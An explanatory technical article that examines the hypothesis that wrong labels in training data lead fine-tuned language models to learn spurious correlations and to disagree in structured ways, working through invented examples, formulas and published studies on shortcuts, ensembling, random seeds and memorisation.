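# Label noise as a cause of spurious correlations and structured disagreement between fine-tuned language models

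## The claim and the terms it uses

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, such as a scathing film review marked positive. Text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, learn from labelled examples, including the wrongly labelled ones. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) suggested that wrong labels lead a language model to learn spurious correlations, which are links between features of a text and its label that do not reflect the task. On this account, models that rely on such links make mistakes in a structured way, and separately trained models disagree more often, while average accuracy hardly changes.

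The three researchers offered the idea as a hypothesis, in two sentences of an appendix (E.3), to explain why averaging several models improved the detection of label errors far more than it improved accuracy on the task itself. They did not test it directly. If it is right, anyone who checks only accuracy will miss part of the harm that label errors do.

### Fine-tuning, seeds and loss

A pre-trained language model has been trained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning turns it into a classifier for one task. The practitioner starts from the pre-trained weights (the numbers that determine the model's output), adds a small output layer that gives one score per category, and trains all the weights for a few passes over labelled examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this hundreds of times with a 340-million-weight version of BERT,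 a widely used Google model. Only the 2,048 weights of the output layer started from random values.

A run is one complete fine-tuning. Two runs on the same data seldom give identical classifiers, because training uses random numbers, and an integer called the random seed determines them. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) list what the seed controls for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT: the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dodge and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights and data order. On each of three small datasets, they combined 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per dataset, and found that the two factors contributed about equally to the spread in scores. Changing the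 starting values of roughly 0.0006% of the model's weights is therefore enough to change the result.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The classifier assigns a probability to every category, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the category on the label:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A classifier might give a glowing review a 95% probability of being positive. If the label is "positive", the loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05. If an annotator wrongly marked the review negative, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0, nearly sixty times as large. Chong and colleagues therefore look for label errors by ranking examples by loss, using only examples that the model has not trained on, and checking those with the highest loss. During training, the same large loss is unwelcome because it pushes the weights towards anything that would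 make the wrong label more probable.

### Three kinds of label noise

If 50 reviews are mislabelled in a set of 1,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, the error rate is 5% whichever 50 they are. But which reviews are mislabelled makes a big difference to what a model learns from the set.

Under uniform noise, the errors fall at random, about 25 in each class. Under class-dependent noise, the error rate depends on a review's true class but not otherwise on its text. For example, 40 unfavourable reviews might be marked positive and only 10 favourable ones negative because the annotators' form had "positive" selected by default. Under feature-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the content of the text. Suppose 200 of the reviews praise the soundtrack, half of them favourable to the film and half unfavourable, and annotators in a hurry mark 50 of the unfavourable ones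 positive. Those 50 would be the only errors in the dataset. Real cases are similar. Chong and colleagues print a review from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, that was labelled "positive" although the reviewer, who admired the production and the soundtrack, called the content "pretty horrible".

The table gives the expected result for the 200 soundtrack reviews.

| Noise | Wrong labels among the 200 | Share of the 200 labelled positive | Share of all 1,000 labelled positive |
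|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Class-dependent | 10 | 53% | 53% |
| Feature-dependent | 50 | 75% | 55% |

On average, only feature-dependent noise makes praise for the soundtrack predict a positive label. In any real dataset, though, random flips are spread unevenly, so some words will gain a small accidental association with a label.

Other papers use different names for the types of label noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the terms "symmetric", "class-conditional" and "instance-dependent". It writes instance-dependent noise as $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, where the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ depends on both the text $x$ and the true label $y$.

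Estimates of the label error rate range from about 1% to over 40%, partly because studies count different things. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) puts the rate at 1.20% for CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts in which annotators tagged names word by word; the count includes all the words that are not names. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples it re-checked from two logic datasets. Those annotations include translations of whole sentences into formal logic, which are much easier to get wrong than a choice between "positive" and "negative".

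*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the usual reference for ordinary classification. It estimates an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets, with 2.9% for IMDB and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. The IMDB figure is less certain than it looks, because five crowd workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews counted as errors. Most workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173.

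Expert checks have found higher error rates. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports checks on 160 examples from each of four text datasets. Wrong labels ranged from 6.2% in a paraphrase set to 21.2% in a dialogue set. Because the samples were small, the lower bounds for those two full datasets are 3.0% and 15.8%. The experts may also have missed some errors, because they looked only at examples where an ensemble of language models disagreed with the label.

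Errors are also more common in some classes than in others, which uniform noise would not produce. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds that about 10.5% of labels are wrong overall, but 4% for file folders and 31% for letters, mostly where a letter is hard to tell from a memo. Many of these figures describe test data, and *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) notes that dataset builders usually check training data less carefully. The 5% error rate in the invented reviews is not unusual.

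### Core features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label and stays reliable in new data. In a film review, the core feature is the reviewer's verdict. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation instead of a core feature.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. Their own subject is how to predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a problem, but the definition is general. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ beyond what the core part supplies. In the data the model meets after training, it carries none:

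$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The soundtrack reviews under feature-dependent noise contain a spurious correlation. Among unfavourable reviews in the training data, half of those that praise the soundtrack are labelled positive, and none of the others are. That difference disappears among new reviews with correct labels.

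The condition "beyond what the core part supplies" excludes words that accompany a label because they express what the task is about, such as "wonderful" in a film review. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from a looser definition that would include such words, since it counts any attribute that changes the probability of a label as spuriously correlated with it. The paper's own experiment shows why they should be excluded. Ravuru and Srivastava picked out words and patterns that were strongly associated with one label in two review datasets, had a language model rewrite the texts to remove each one while keeping the meaning, and measured how far BERT's predictions moved. None of the 13 features they could test produced a significant shift.

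The same procedure gave a different result on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where BERT relied on 9 of 10 candidate features and RoBERTa on 6. One of the ten features was very strongly associated with its label (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model used it. So a correlation in the data does not show that a model uses it as a shortcut. Showing that requires changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

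SNLI, a similar dataset, is the standard real example. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, one sentence alone should be nearly useless for predicting it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that a small model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 61.6%, while always guessing the most common class gives 33.3%. The same model with both sentences scored 89.4%.

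This comes from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a contradiction, many negated the premise, so a boy in a large pool became "Nobody is in a pool". The words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times in hypotheses labelled as contradictions and never in hypotheses with another label. When asked for an entailment, workers used more general terms, so a dog in a field became an animal outside.

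The 61.6% measures how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. A model that receives both sentences could in principle ignore this information, but a second test by Román Jaimes suggests that the classifier relied on it. He kept each hypothesis fixed and had language models edit the premise until the correct label changed. Before any corrective training, the classifier labeled both versions correctly in only 63.5% of pairs.

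Shortcuts exist even in data with no wrong labels. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict its premise, so labeling it a contradiction is correct. The claim therefore has to be that label noise adds to the shortcuts found in clean data.

### Disagreement, shared errors and run-dependent errors

Disagreement between two models is the share of test examples on which they give different labels. With more than two models, Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, average over all pairs. For $m$ models and $n$ examples, where $\hat{y}_i^k$ is the label that model $i$ gives to example $k$:

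$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{2}{n\,m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^k \neq \hat{y}_j^k\right)$$

They also give an extreme case in which two models each score 50%, but one is right on exactly the half where the other is wrong. The models have equal accuracy and disagree on every example. A milder example uses ten invented reviews and three runs to distinguish the kinds of mistake.

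| Review | Correct label | Run A | Run B | Run C | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive | none |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | negative | none |
| 3 | positive | positive | positive | positive | none |
| 4 | negative | negative | negative | negative | none |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive | positive | none |
| 6 | negative | positive | positive | positive | shared |
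| 7 | negative | positive | positive | positive | shared |
| 8 | positive | negative | positive | positive | run-dependent |
| 9 | negative | negative | positive | negative | run-dependent |
| 10 | positive | positive | positive | negative | run-dependent |

Every run scores 70%, and every pair disagrees on two reviews, so disagreement is 20%. Reviews 6 and 7 are shared errors, which nearly every run makes. Reviews 8 to 10 are run-dependent errors, which only some runs make. A majority vote of the three runs would correct the run-dependent errors and score 80%, but it would still get reviews 6 and 7 wrong. An ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several models, tends to help for the same reason.

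With two categories, the disagreement rate equals the sum of the two models' error rates minus twice the share of examples that both get wrong. Here that is 30% + 30% − 40% = 20%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how often two models disagree. Two runs that are each 70% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the reviews.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) report real runs that fall somewhere in between. They fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model with five seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Average accuracy was 85.05%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.24 points, yet pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 5.2% of questions. Both runs in a pair were wrong on 12.3%, so more than four in five of one run's mistakes were also mistakes of the other.

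Errors are structured when they concentrate on examples that have a feature in common. If reviews 6 and 7 both describe bad films with good soundtracks, the runs' errors on them are structured as well as shared. Structured errors can also be run-dependent, if one run relies on soundtracks and another on the names of actors.

### The claim as four links

The hypothesis packs four statements into a chain:

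1. Noisy labels increase a model's reliance on shortcuts.
2. Shortcuts produce structured errors.
3. Different runs pick up different shortcuts, so disagreement rises.
4. Average accuracy barely changes.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. A model can rely on a shortcut without making extra mistakes as long as the shortcut keeps working. For example, answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody is" appears would cause almost no errors on test data collected the same way as SNLI. Errors can be structured while disagreement stays flat or even falls, if every run learns the same shortcut, such as the rule about soundtracks. Disagreement can also rise without any shortcut if each run memorises different wrong labels, fitting them by incidental details that carry over to no other example. Stable accuracy, on its own, is also what we would expect if label noise had no effect.

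Link 4 is also ambiguous because "accuracy" can mean accuracy against the labels as given or against corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues distinguish the two, while Chong and colleagues wrote only of "top-line performance". The gap between them can be large. Suppose a test set contains the same soundtrack errors as the 1,000 invented reviews. A perfect classifier scores 95% on the labels as given, because 50 of them are wrong. A classifier that calls every review with a good soundtrack positive, and judges the rest perfectly, also scores 95%. On corrected labels, the perfect classifier scores 100% and the other scores 90%.

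## The 2022 study that proposed the claim

Chong and colleagues set out to find label errors, so the evidence behind their hypothesis comes from experiments that had a different purpose.

### Ranking examples by loss

Their method of ranking examples by loss needs held-out examples, because a model may memorise the wrong labels it trains on and then have low loss on them. To search a training set for wrong labels, a practitioner splits it into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

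*Working with Label Errors in NLP*, Chong, Hong and Manning's (2022) plain-language summary of the study, gives the example of an Amazon product review that opens with "I DO NOT RECOMEND THIS PRODUCT!!" but was labeled "neutral".

The precision of such a search is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags. A checker who reads further down the list raises recall and usually lowers precision, so researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off over every stopping point and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers verify the errors in three datasets: IMDB, Amazon Reviews and Recon. On these datasets, the area was 0.09 to 0.36 higher for pre-trained models than for existing methods.

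The ensemble version ranks the examples by the loss of an average over three models. The models come from a hyperparameter sweep, a series of training runs with different settings, such as how far the weights move at each step.

### Adding realistic label errors

To score a label-error detector, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they often flip some labels at random in a clean dataset. Chong and colleagues object that human errors are usually related to the text. In TweetNLP, a set of tweets in which annotators marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, random noise might relabel the noun "advice" as an adjective, but two crowd workers had confused it with the verb "advise".

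Several crowd workers had tagged the same words, so the researchers could use the workers' actual mistakes as noise. They compared three ways of using these mistakes against two kinds of artificial noise.

| Noise | Source of the wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Random flips |
| Class-dependent | Random flips at rates that depend on the true class |
| Dissenting label | Single workers' answers that differ from the reference label |
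| Dissenting worker | Differing answers, taken worker by worker |
| Crowd majority | The most common answer among the workers, where it differs from the reference label |

The researchers call the last three kinds "human-originated noise". All three are feature-dependent, because workers are more likely to make mistakes on some words than on others. For each kind of noise, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model in the same family as BERT, at eight noise levels from 0 to 20%.

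Accuracy on clean test labels remained high under uniform and class-dependent noise, consistent with earlier work that found high accuracy even with a hundred noisy examples for each clean one. Accuracy fell under human-originated noise, most of all under crowd-majority noise, and the loss was roughly proportional to the amount of noise. According to Chong and colleagues, models began to reproduce patterns of human error when as few as 5 to 15% of the training labels were wrong. They attribute the difference between noise types to "erroneous features" that a model can learn from systematic mistakes but not from random flips.

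A noisy test set can hide this damage. On a version of the data called TweetNLP-M, the model scored 89.3% against the noisy test labels but 82.0% against the correct ones. Noisy labels raise a model's score only on items where it gives the same wrong answer as the annotators, so the model must have done that on at least 7.3% of the test items.

Accidental label errors have a similar effect. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned a DeBERTa-v3 model on four datasets with the original, partly wrong labels. Its accuracy was 76% against the original test labels and 73% against corrected ones. GPT-4, which answered without any training on those datasets, rose from 73% to 83%. Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the study's design, since experts re-checked only the labels that an ensemble including GPT-4 disagreed with. DeBERTa's drop is stronger evidence, because the model must have given the annotators'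 wrong answer more often than the right one on the corrected examples. But a version of the same model first trained on sentence-pair data stayed at 87% against both sets of labels, so fine-tuning on flawed labels does not always have this effect.

The TweetNLP experiment is the study's best evidence for link 1, the step from noisy labels to shortcuts. The researchers changed only the training labels, and the models learned the annotators' mistakes. A rule such as "words that resemble verbs are verbs" would count as a spurious correlation, but nobody identified the rules the models had learned or edited the inputs to see whether the predictions would change. The models may have learned many narrow exceptions instead of one general shortcut.

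Link 4 holds that average accuracy barely changes, and the results only partly support it. Realistic noise lowered true accuracy, and by a lot at the higher levels. The link still holds at low noise levels, where the loss is small. It can also hold for measured accuracy, which can stay high while true accuracy falls, but this doesn't happen in every case. Chong and colleagues found that wrong test labels usually make a model look worse than it is, and they estimate that cleaning a small percentage of test items would raise measured performance by 1 to 2% in many applications. Only the harder kinds of noise, at higher levels, made models look better.

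Wrong labels can also hide differences between models. In a sweep of 25 models on IMDB with 5% noise, Chong and colleagues tried to select the best model using three versions of the validation set (the examples set aside for comparing candidates). With the noisy version, they selected the tenth-best model, which had a true accuracy of 94.2%. With a partly corrected version, they selected the fourth best, at 95.1%, and with the clean version, they selected the best, at 95.8%.

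### The losses of wrong labels

Chong and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to compare the losses of noisy and clean items. For two samples of equal size, this distance is the average absolute difference between the losses when both lists are sorted and paired in order.

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| a_{(i)} - b_{(i)} \right|$$

If three clean items have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three noisy ones have 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3, the differences are 2, 3 and 4, and the distance is 3. A large distance means that wrongly labelled items are easy to tell from clean ones by their losses.

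The distance was 5.62 for uniform noise, 2.33 for crowd-majority noise and 2.67 for real errors in IMDB. When the noisy losses are higher throughout, the distance equals the gap between the average noisy loss and the average clean loss. Because loss is a logarithm, a gap of 5.62 then means that the model typically gives a correct label about 280 times the probability it gives a wrong one. The factor is about 10 for crowd-majority noise and about 14 for the IMDB errors.

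So random flips are far easier to detect than real errors, which crowd-majority noise imitates much more closely. The match is only approximate because tagging words and judging film reviews are different tasks with different numbers of categories.

The low losses fit the idea that models learn the annotators' mistakes, but they also have a simpler explanation. People make most of their mistakes on hard items, and a model trained on perfect labels would probably be unsure about many of the same items. It would then give the wrong label a fair amount of probability without having learned anything false.

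### Two observations and a hypothesis

The hypothesis itself came from the results with ensembles. Chong and colleagues noticed that averaging models raised accuracy on the task by only about 1.2%. When they used the averaged models to find label errors, precision rose by 12.5% and recall fell by 4.3%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose by 4.7%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

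In the 2022 study, detection scores also varied between models about three times as much as task accuracy did, even when the models differed only in their random seed.

These numbers suggest that the models disagreed, because averaging removes a false alarm only if the other models do not raise it too. If averaging removes many, the models must have been making different mistakes despite their similar accuracies. Chong and colleagues suggested in the appendix that label noise caused this disagreement. They cited two 2022 papers in support, one by Watson and colleagues on whether identically built models rely on the same features, and one by Jiang and colleagues on disagreement between separately trained models.

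The researchers did not measure how often their models disagreed or which features the models used. The two observations also lack a control with clean labels, so they show how much averaging helped models trained on noisy data, but not whether it would have helped less if the labels had been correct.

### Ordinary reasons for the ensembling gain

Arithmetic could explain much of the large gap between 1.2% and 12.5%. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 film reviews, 50 of them mislabeled, and a checker flags every review whose label differs from the model's prediction. With two categories, this is the same as flagging every review with a loss above 0.69. The numbers below are invented.

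| | One model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong labels among them | 36 | 34 |
| False alarms | 24 | 14 |
| Precision | 60% | 71% |
| Recall | 72% | 68% |
| F1 | 65% | 69% |
| Accuracy on the labels as given | 94.0% | 95.2% |

The ensemble changes the prediction for only twelve reviews. This raises accuracy by 1.2 points, because accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 reviews, and precision by about 11 points, because precision is calculated over only the flagged ones. The pattern is close to the one in the study, and it can arise without any difference between how the models handle the task and how they handle label errors.

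The example requires the models to disagree on a few reviews, since otherwise averaging would change nothing. But models disagree for many reasons. The three models in each of the study's ensembles had different training settings, which would make them differ even with clean data.

Recall fell as precision rose. If both were measured on the same data, the search must have flagged fewer items, which may account for part of the gain in precision. Averaging tends to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, so fewer examples cross a fixed threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this problem because it covers all thresholds, and in the main results of Chong and colleagues, ensembling raised it by only 0 to 0.07. That gain is still useful for cleaning a dataset, but much less remarkable than 12.5%.

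Averaging also improves losses for a mathematical reason. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so the loss of an average probability can never exceed the average of the separate losses:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_i$$

The two sides are equal only if all the models give the same probability. Suppose a review is labelled correctly and three models give that label probabilities of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.80. The first model's loss is 3.9, which would put the review near the top of the list to check. The average probability is 0.51, with a loss of 0.68, so averaging removes the false alarm. If the first model had given 0.60 instead, the average would be 0.70, and averaging would reduce that model's loss from 0.51 to 0.36. Accuracy would stay the same because the model was already right. Averaging can therefore improve loss on every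 example where the models differ, including those where the predicted label, and so the accuracy, doesn't change.

The same gap appears in ensembles that were not built to find label errors. In *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five kinds of pre-trained model with many different settings on six datasets. They compared the model that did best on the validation data with an average of the best five. On a set of news articles, averaging cut the loss by 15%, from 0.2085 to 0.1768, but cut the error rate by less than 2%, from 4.62% to 4.55%. On IMDB, the loss fell by 19% and the error rate by 9%. With the full training data, the loss fell by a larger proportion than the error rate on all six datasets.

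Averaging models does not always improve on the best single model. On the news articles, averaging five randomly chosen models gave a loss of 0.5032, more than twice that of the best single model. Pineda Arango and colleagues did not vary the label noise, so their results cannot rule it out as a contributing cause. IMDB, for example, already contains wrong labels.

Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of similarly useful confidence in other detection tasks. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested how well the confidence of BERT-based ensembles picked out texts of a kind missing from their training data. Its new ensemble was about as accurate as a set of three classifiers that shared one fine-tuned BERT, but its false-alarm rate was 7.6% lower at a threshold that caught 95% of the unusual texts.

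The most direct challenge to the hypothesis comes from models that were never fine-tuned on the noisy labels. To find label errors, Nahum and colleagues used an ensemble of four large language models, each with four different prompts, to label the texts without fine-tuning. As they added members to the ensemble, its F1 score for detecting errors rose and varied less. Noise in fine-tuning labels cannot explain that gain, because the models were not fine-tuned. They may have seen the datasets during pre-training, but Nahum and colleagues point out that memorising the wrong labels would make a model worse at finding them.

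This shows that an ensemble can get better at finding label errors without the mechanism that Chong and colleagues proposed, though that mechanism may still have operated in their own ensembles. Four different language models with four different prompts have many sources of disagreement besides this mechanism, more than three fine-tuned copies of one model do.

The greater variation in detection scores has a similarly ordinary explanation. If a new seed changes the predictions on ten of 1,000 reviews, accuracy can move by at most one percentage point. Precision over a list of 50 flagged reviews could move by up to 20 points if all ten changes involve reviews entering or leaving the list. Detection also depends on the exact probabilities, which can shift substantially without changing any predicted label. These effects could easily produce a threefold difference in variation.

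A fair test would start with two copies of a training set, one with clean labels and one with realistic errors. The experimenter would fine-tune several models on each copy, changing only the seed, then use each group to search the same held-out data for the same label errors. If the hypothesis is right, the models trained on the noisy copy would disagree more and gain more from averaging. If both groups gained equally, the ordinary explanations would be enough to account for the gain.

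### Random between runs, structured within a run

The study's main text refers to "random spurious correlations", while its appendix describes structured errors. Both descriptions can apply to the same models. Chance may determine which shortcut a model learns in a given run, while the mistakes that follow from that shortcut all fall on the same kind of example.

Suppose noisy labels make ten shortcuts available, and each run learns one of them at random. Each shortcut causes errors on a different group of 20 reviews, so every run makes 20 errors. Two runs will usually learn different shortcuts and then disagree on 40 reviews. A majority vote of three runs goes wrong only if at least two of them share a shortcut, which happens 28% of the time, so the vote makes 5.6 errors on average instead of 20. If the hypothesis is right, ensembles would do very well in this sort of situation.

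The study's remark about ensembles depends on mistakes differing from run to run, but its clearest evidence that models learn from label errors, the TweetNLP experiment, concerns mistakes that runs may well share. The models in that experiment learned mistakes that were common among the annotators, and crowd-majority noise contains the most widely shared mistakes. If every run learns them, averaging will not remove them.

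*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) provides a way to tell whether a run's mistakes come in groups. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Across many seeds, the variance of accuracy on $N$ examples splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\right]$$

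The first sum measures how unstable each example is by itself, and the second measures whether examples go right or wrong together. The paper applied this to BERT models that differed only in their seed. The second sum was fairly small on standard test sets but much larger on "analysis datasets", which are built to probe particular weaknesses. The first sum was about the same size on both. So changing the seed can change how a model treats a whole group of similar examples, and this may barely show up on an ordinary test set. The paper did not examine label noise as a cause.

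The formula also shows why measuring disagreement would not have settled the matter. Suppose many runs are tested on 100 reviews of bad films with good soundtracks. In one case, half the runs rely on soundtracks and misjudge all 100 reviews, while the other half misjudge none. In the other case, each run has an independent 50% chance of misjudging each review. In both cases, half of all runs get any given review wrong, and the average disagreement between two runs is 50%. But the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 50 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second.

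## Why label noise could push a model towards shortcuts

Link 1 of the claim is that noisy labels increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. A wrong label doesn't obviously favour a shortcut over a core feature, so this link needs a mechanism, and three are plausible. If a model memorises examples that its learned features don't predict, wrong labels may shrink the core feature's advantage over the shortcut. The errors may also follow some feature of the text, which then predicts the recorded labels. Finally, random errors may happen to fall on texts that share a rare word.

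### The cost of memorising exceptions

A network is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Many settings of the weights will do this. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued that training tends towards settings that memorise few examples. If a shortcut gives the right label for nearly all the training data, a model can use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

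Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image datasets common in this literature. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers trained models of increasing size and gave extra weight to the rare groups. On CelebA, the smallest model misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while the largest models, which fitted all the training data, misclassified more than 60%. Average error fell over the same range. In simulated data, larger models stopped doing worse on the rare groups once the researchers replaced the shortcut with random values.

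There is also some evidence of memorisation inside deep networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three neurons in a network trained on Waterbirds. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points in the rare groups and at most about 2 in the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if those neurons had stored individual training images.

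Those studies examine exceptions to a shortcut rather than wrong labels. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, extend the argument to uniform label noise. They analyse a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. A few features are core, a few are shortcuts, and a very large number are irrelevant. The irrelevant features differ so much between examples that the classifier can use them to identify and memorise any example it would otherwise get wrong.

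When several solutions fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves towards the one with the smallest norm. The squared norm is the sum of the squared weights. In this setting, memorising one more example adds roughly a fixed amount $C$ to the squared norm, because the fingerprints of different examples barely overlap. We can therefore compare the solutions' norms by counting the examples each one has to memorise.

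Suppose there are $n$ = 1,000 film reviews, and the genre of the film matches the reviewer's verdict in a share $\gamma$ = 0.9 of them, because most of the documentaries were praised and most of the horror films panned. Annotators then mislabel a share $\eta$ of the reviews at random. A classifier that uses only the verdict must memorise every mislabelled review, which makes $n\eta$. A classifier that uses only genre must memorise the reviews where genre and recorded label differ. These are the correctly labelled exceptions, such as a praised horror film, and the mislabelled reviews that would otherwise have fitted the pattern:

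$$n\left[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\right]$$

When an exception has a wrong label, the genre classifier's wrong prediction matches that label, so the example doesn't count as an error. The core feature's advantage is the genre classifier's error count minus the core classifier's, which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$.

| Noise rate | Core classifier memorises | Genre classifier memorises | Core's advantage | Genuine exceptions among those the genre classifier memorises |
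|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 200 | 260 | 60 | 31% |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 | 14% |

As the last column shows, without noise, every review that contradicts the genre rule is real evidence against it. At 20% noise, only 80 of the 260 contradictions are real, and the other 180 are labelling mistakes.

The core feature always has the advantage in this count, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The shortcut can still win if it is simpler to compute. Let $a$ be the squared size of the weights needed to use the core features and $b$ the squared size needed for the shortcut. The main theorem of Qiao and Low (Theorem 4.2) states that the shortcut classifier has the smaller norm, with high probability, if

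$$a - b \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

Suppose the core features add $50C$ more to a classifier's size than the shortcut does. At 0% and 20% noise, the core classifier is still smaller overall, because its advantages of $100C$ and $60C$ exceed $50C$. At 40% noise its advantage is only $20C$, so the shortcut classifier is smaller. The switch happens at 25% noise, where the advantage is exactly $50C$.

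The theorem compares two extreme classifiers, but a trained model would normally use a mixture of both features. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture can have a smaller norm than either extreme, so they show only that training will not end at the purely core solution. The comparison also depends on the number of reviews, $n$. With ten times as many reviews, the core feature's advantage in the table would be ten times as large at every noise level, while the extra norm needed to use it would stay about the same. With unlimited data and less than 50% uniform noise, the core feature remains the best basis for prediction.

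Their simulations behaved as the theory predicts. They used 1,000 training examples, 3,000 irrelevant features and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time. Without noise, the classifier did almost perfectly even on the examples where the shortcut was wrong. Adding noise raised its error much more on those examples than on the others, and tilted its decision boundary towards the shortcut. Training on more data reduced the errors.

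A linear model is very different from a language model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a nonlinear network, in which the shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. The main theorem covers the case where the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, so it doesn't show how wrong labels affect this competition.

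### Real images and text

Qiao and Low also added noise to real datasets and, using networks pre-trained on other images, compared ordinary training with methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Some of these methods also resist memorising wrong labels, but Qiao and Low found no clear advantage over ordinary training. They conjectured that the failure they had analysed may be less pronounced in practice.

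Their results for ordinary training allow a more direct check of whether noise made the models rely more on shortcuts. If it did, worst-group accuracy should have fallen further than average accuracy. The table shows both accuracies for versions of the two datasets in which the training procedure was not given each image's group.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
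|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 8.8 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 8.9 |
| Waterbirds | 25% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 5.3 |
| CelebA | 0% | 91.9% | 71.7% | 20.2 |
| CelebA | 10% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 10.8 |
| CelebA | 25% | 60.3% | 55.0% | 5.3 |

The gap did not widen on either dataset. This is only weak evidence against the mechanism, because a model close to guessing has little room for a gap, and because Qiao and Low selected the models that did best on the worst group. The drop in average accuracy is also hard to reconcile with link 4 of the claim, that average accuracy hardly changes.

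In the one experiment on text, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to detect toxic comments. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 89.8% without label noise to 67.9% at 10% noise and 55.4% at 25%. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model relied more on shortcuts or became less accurate in general.

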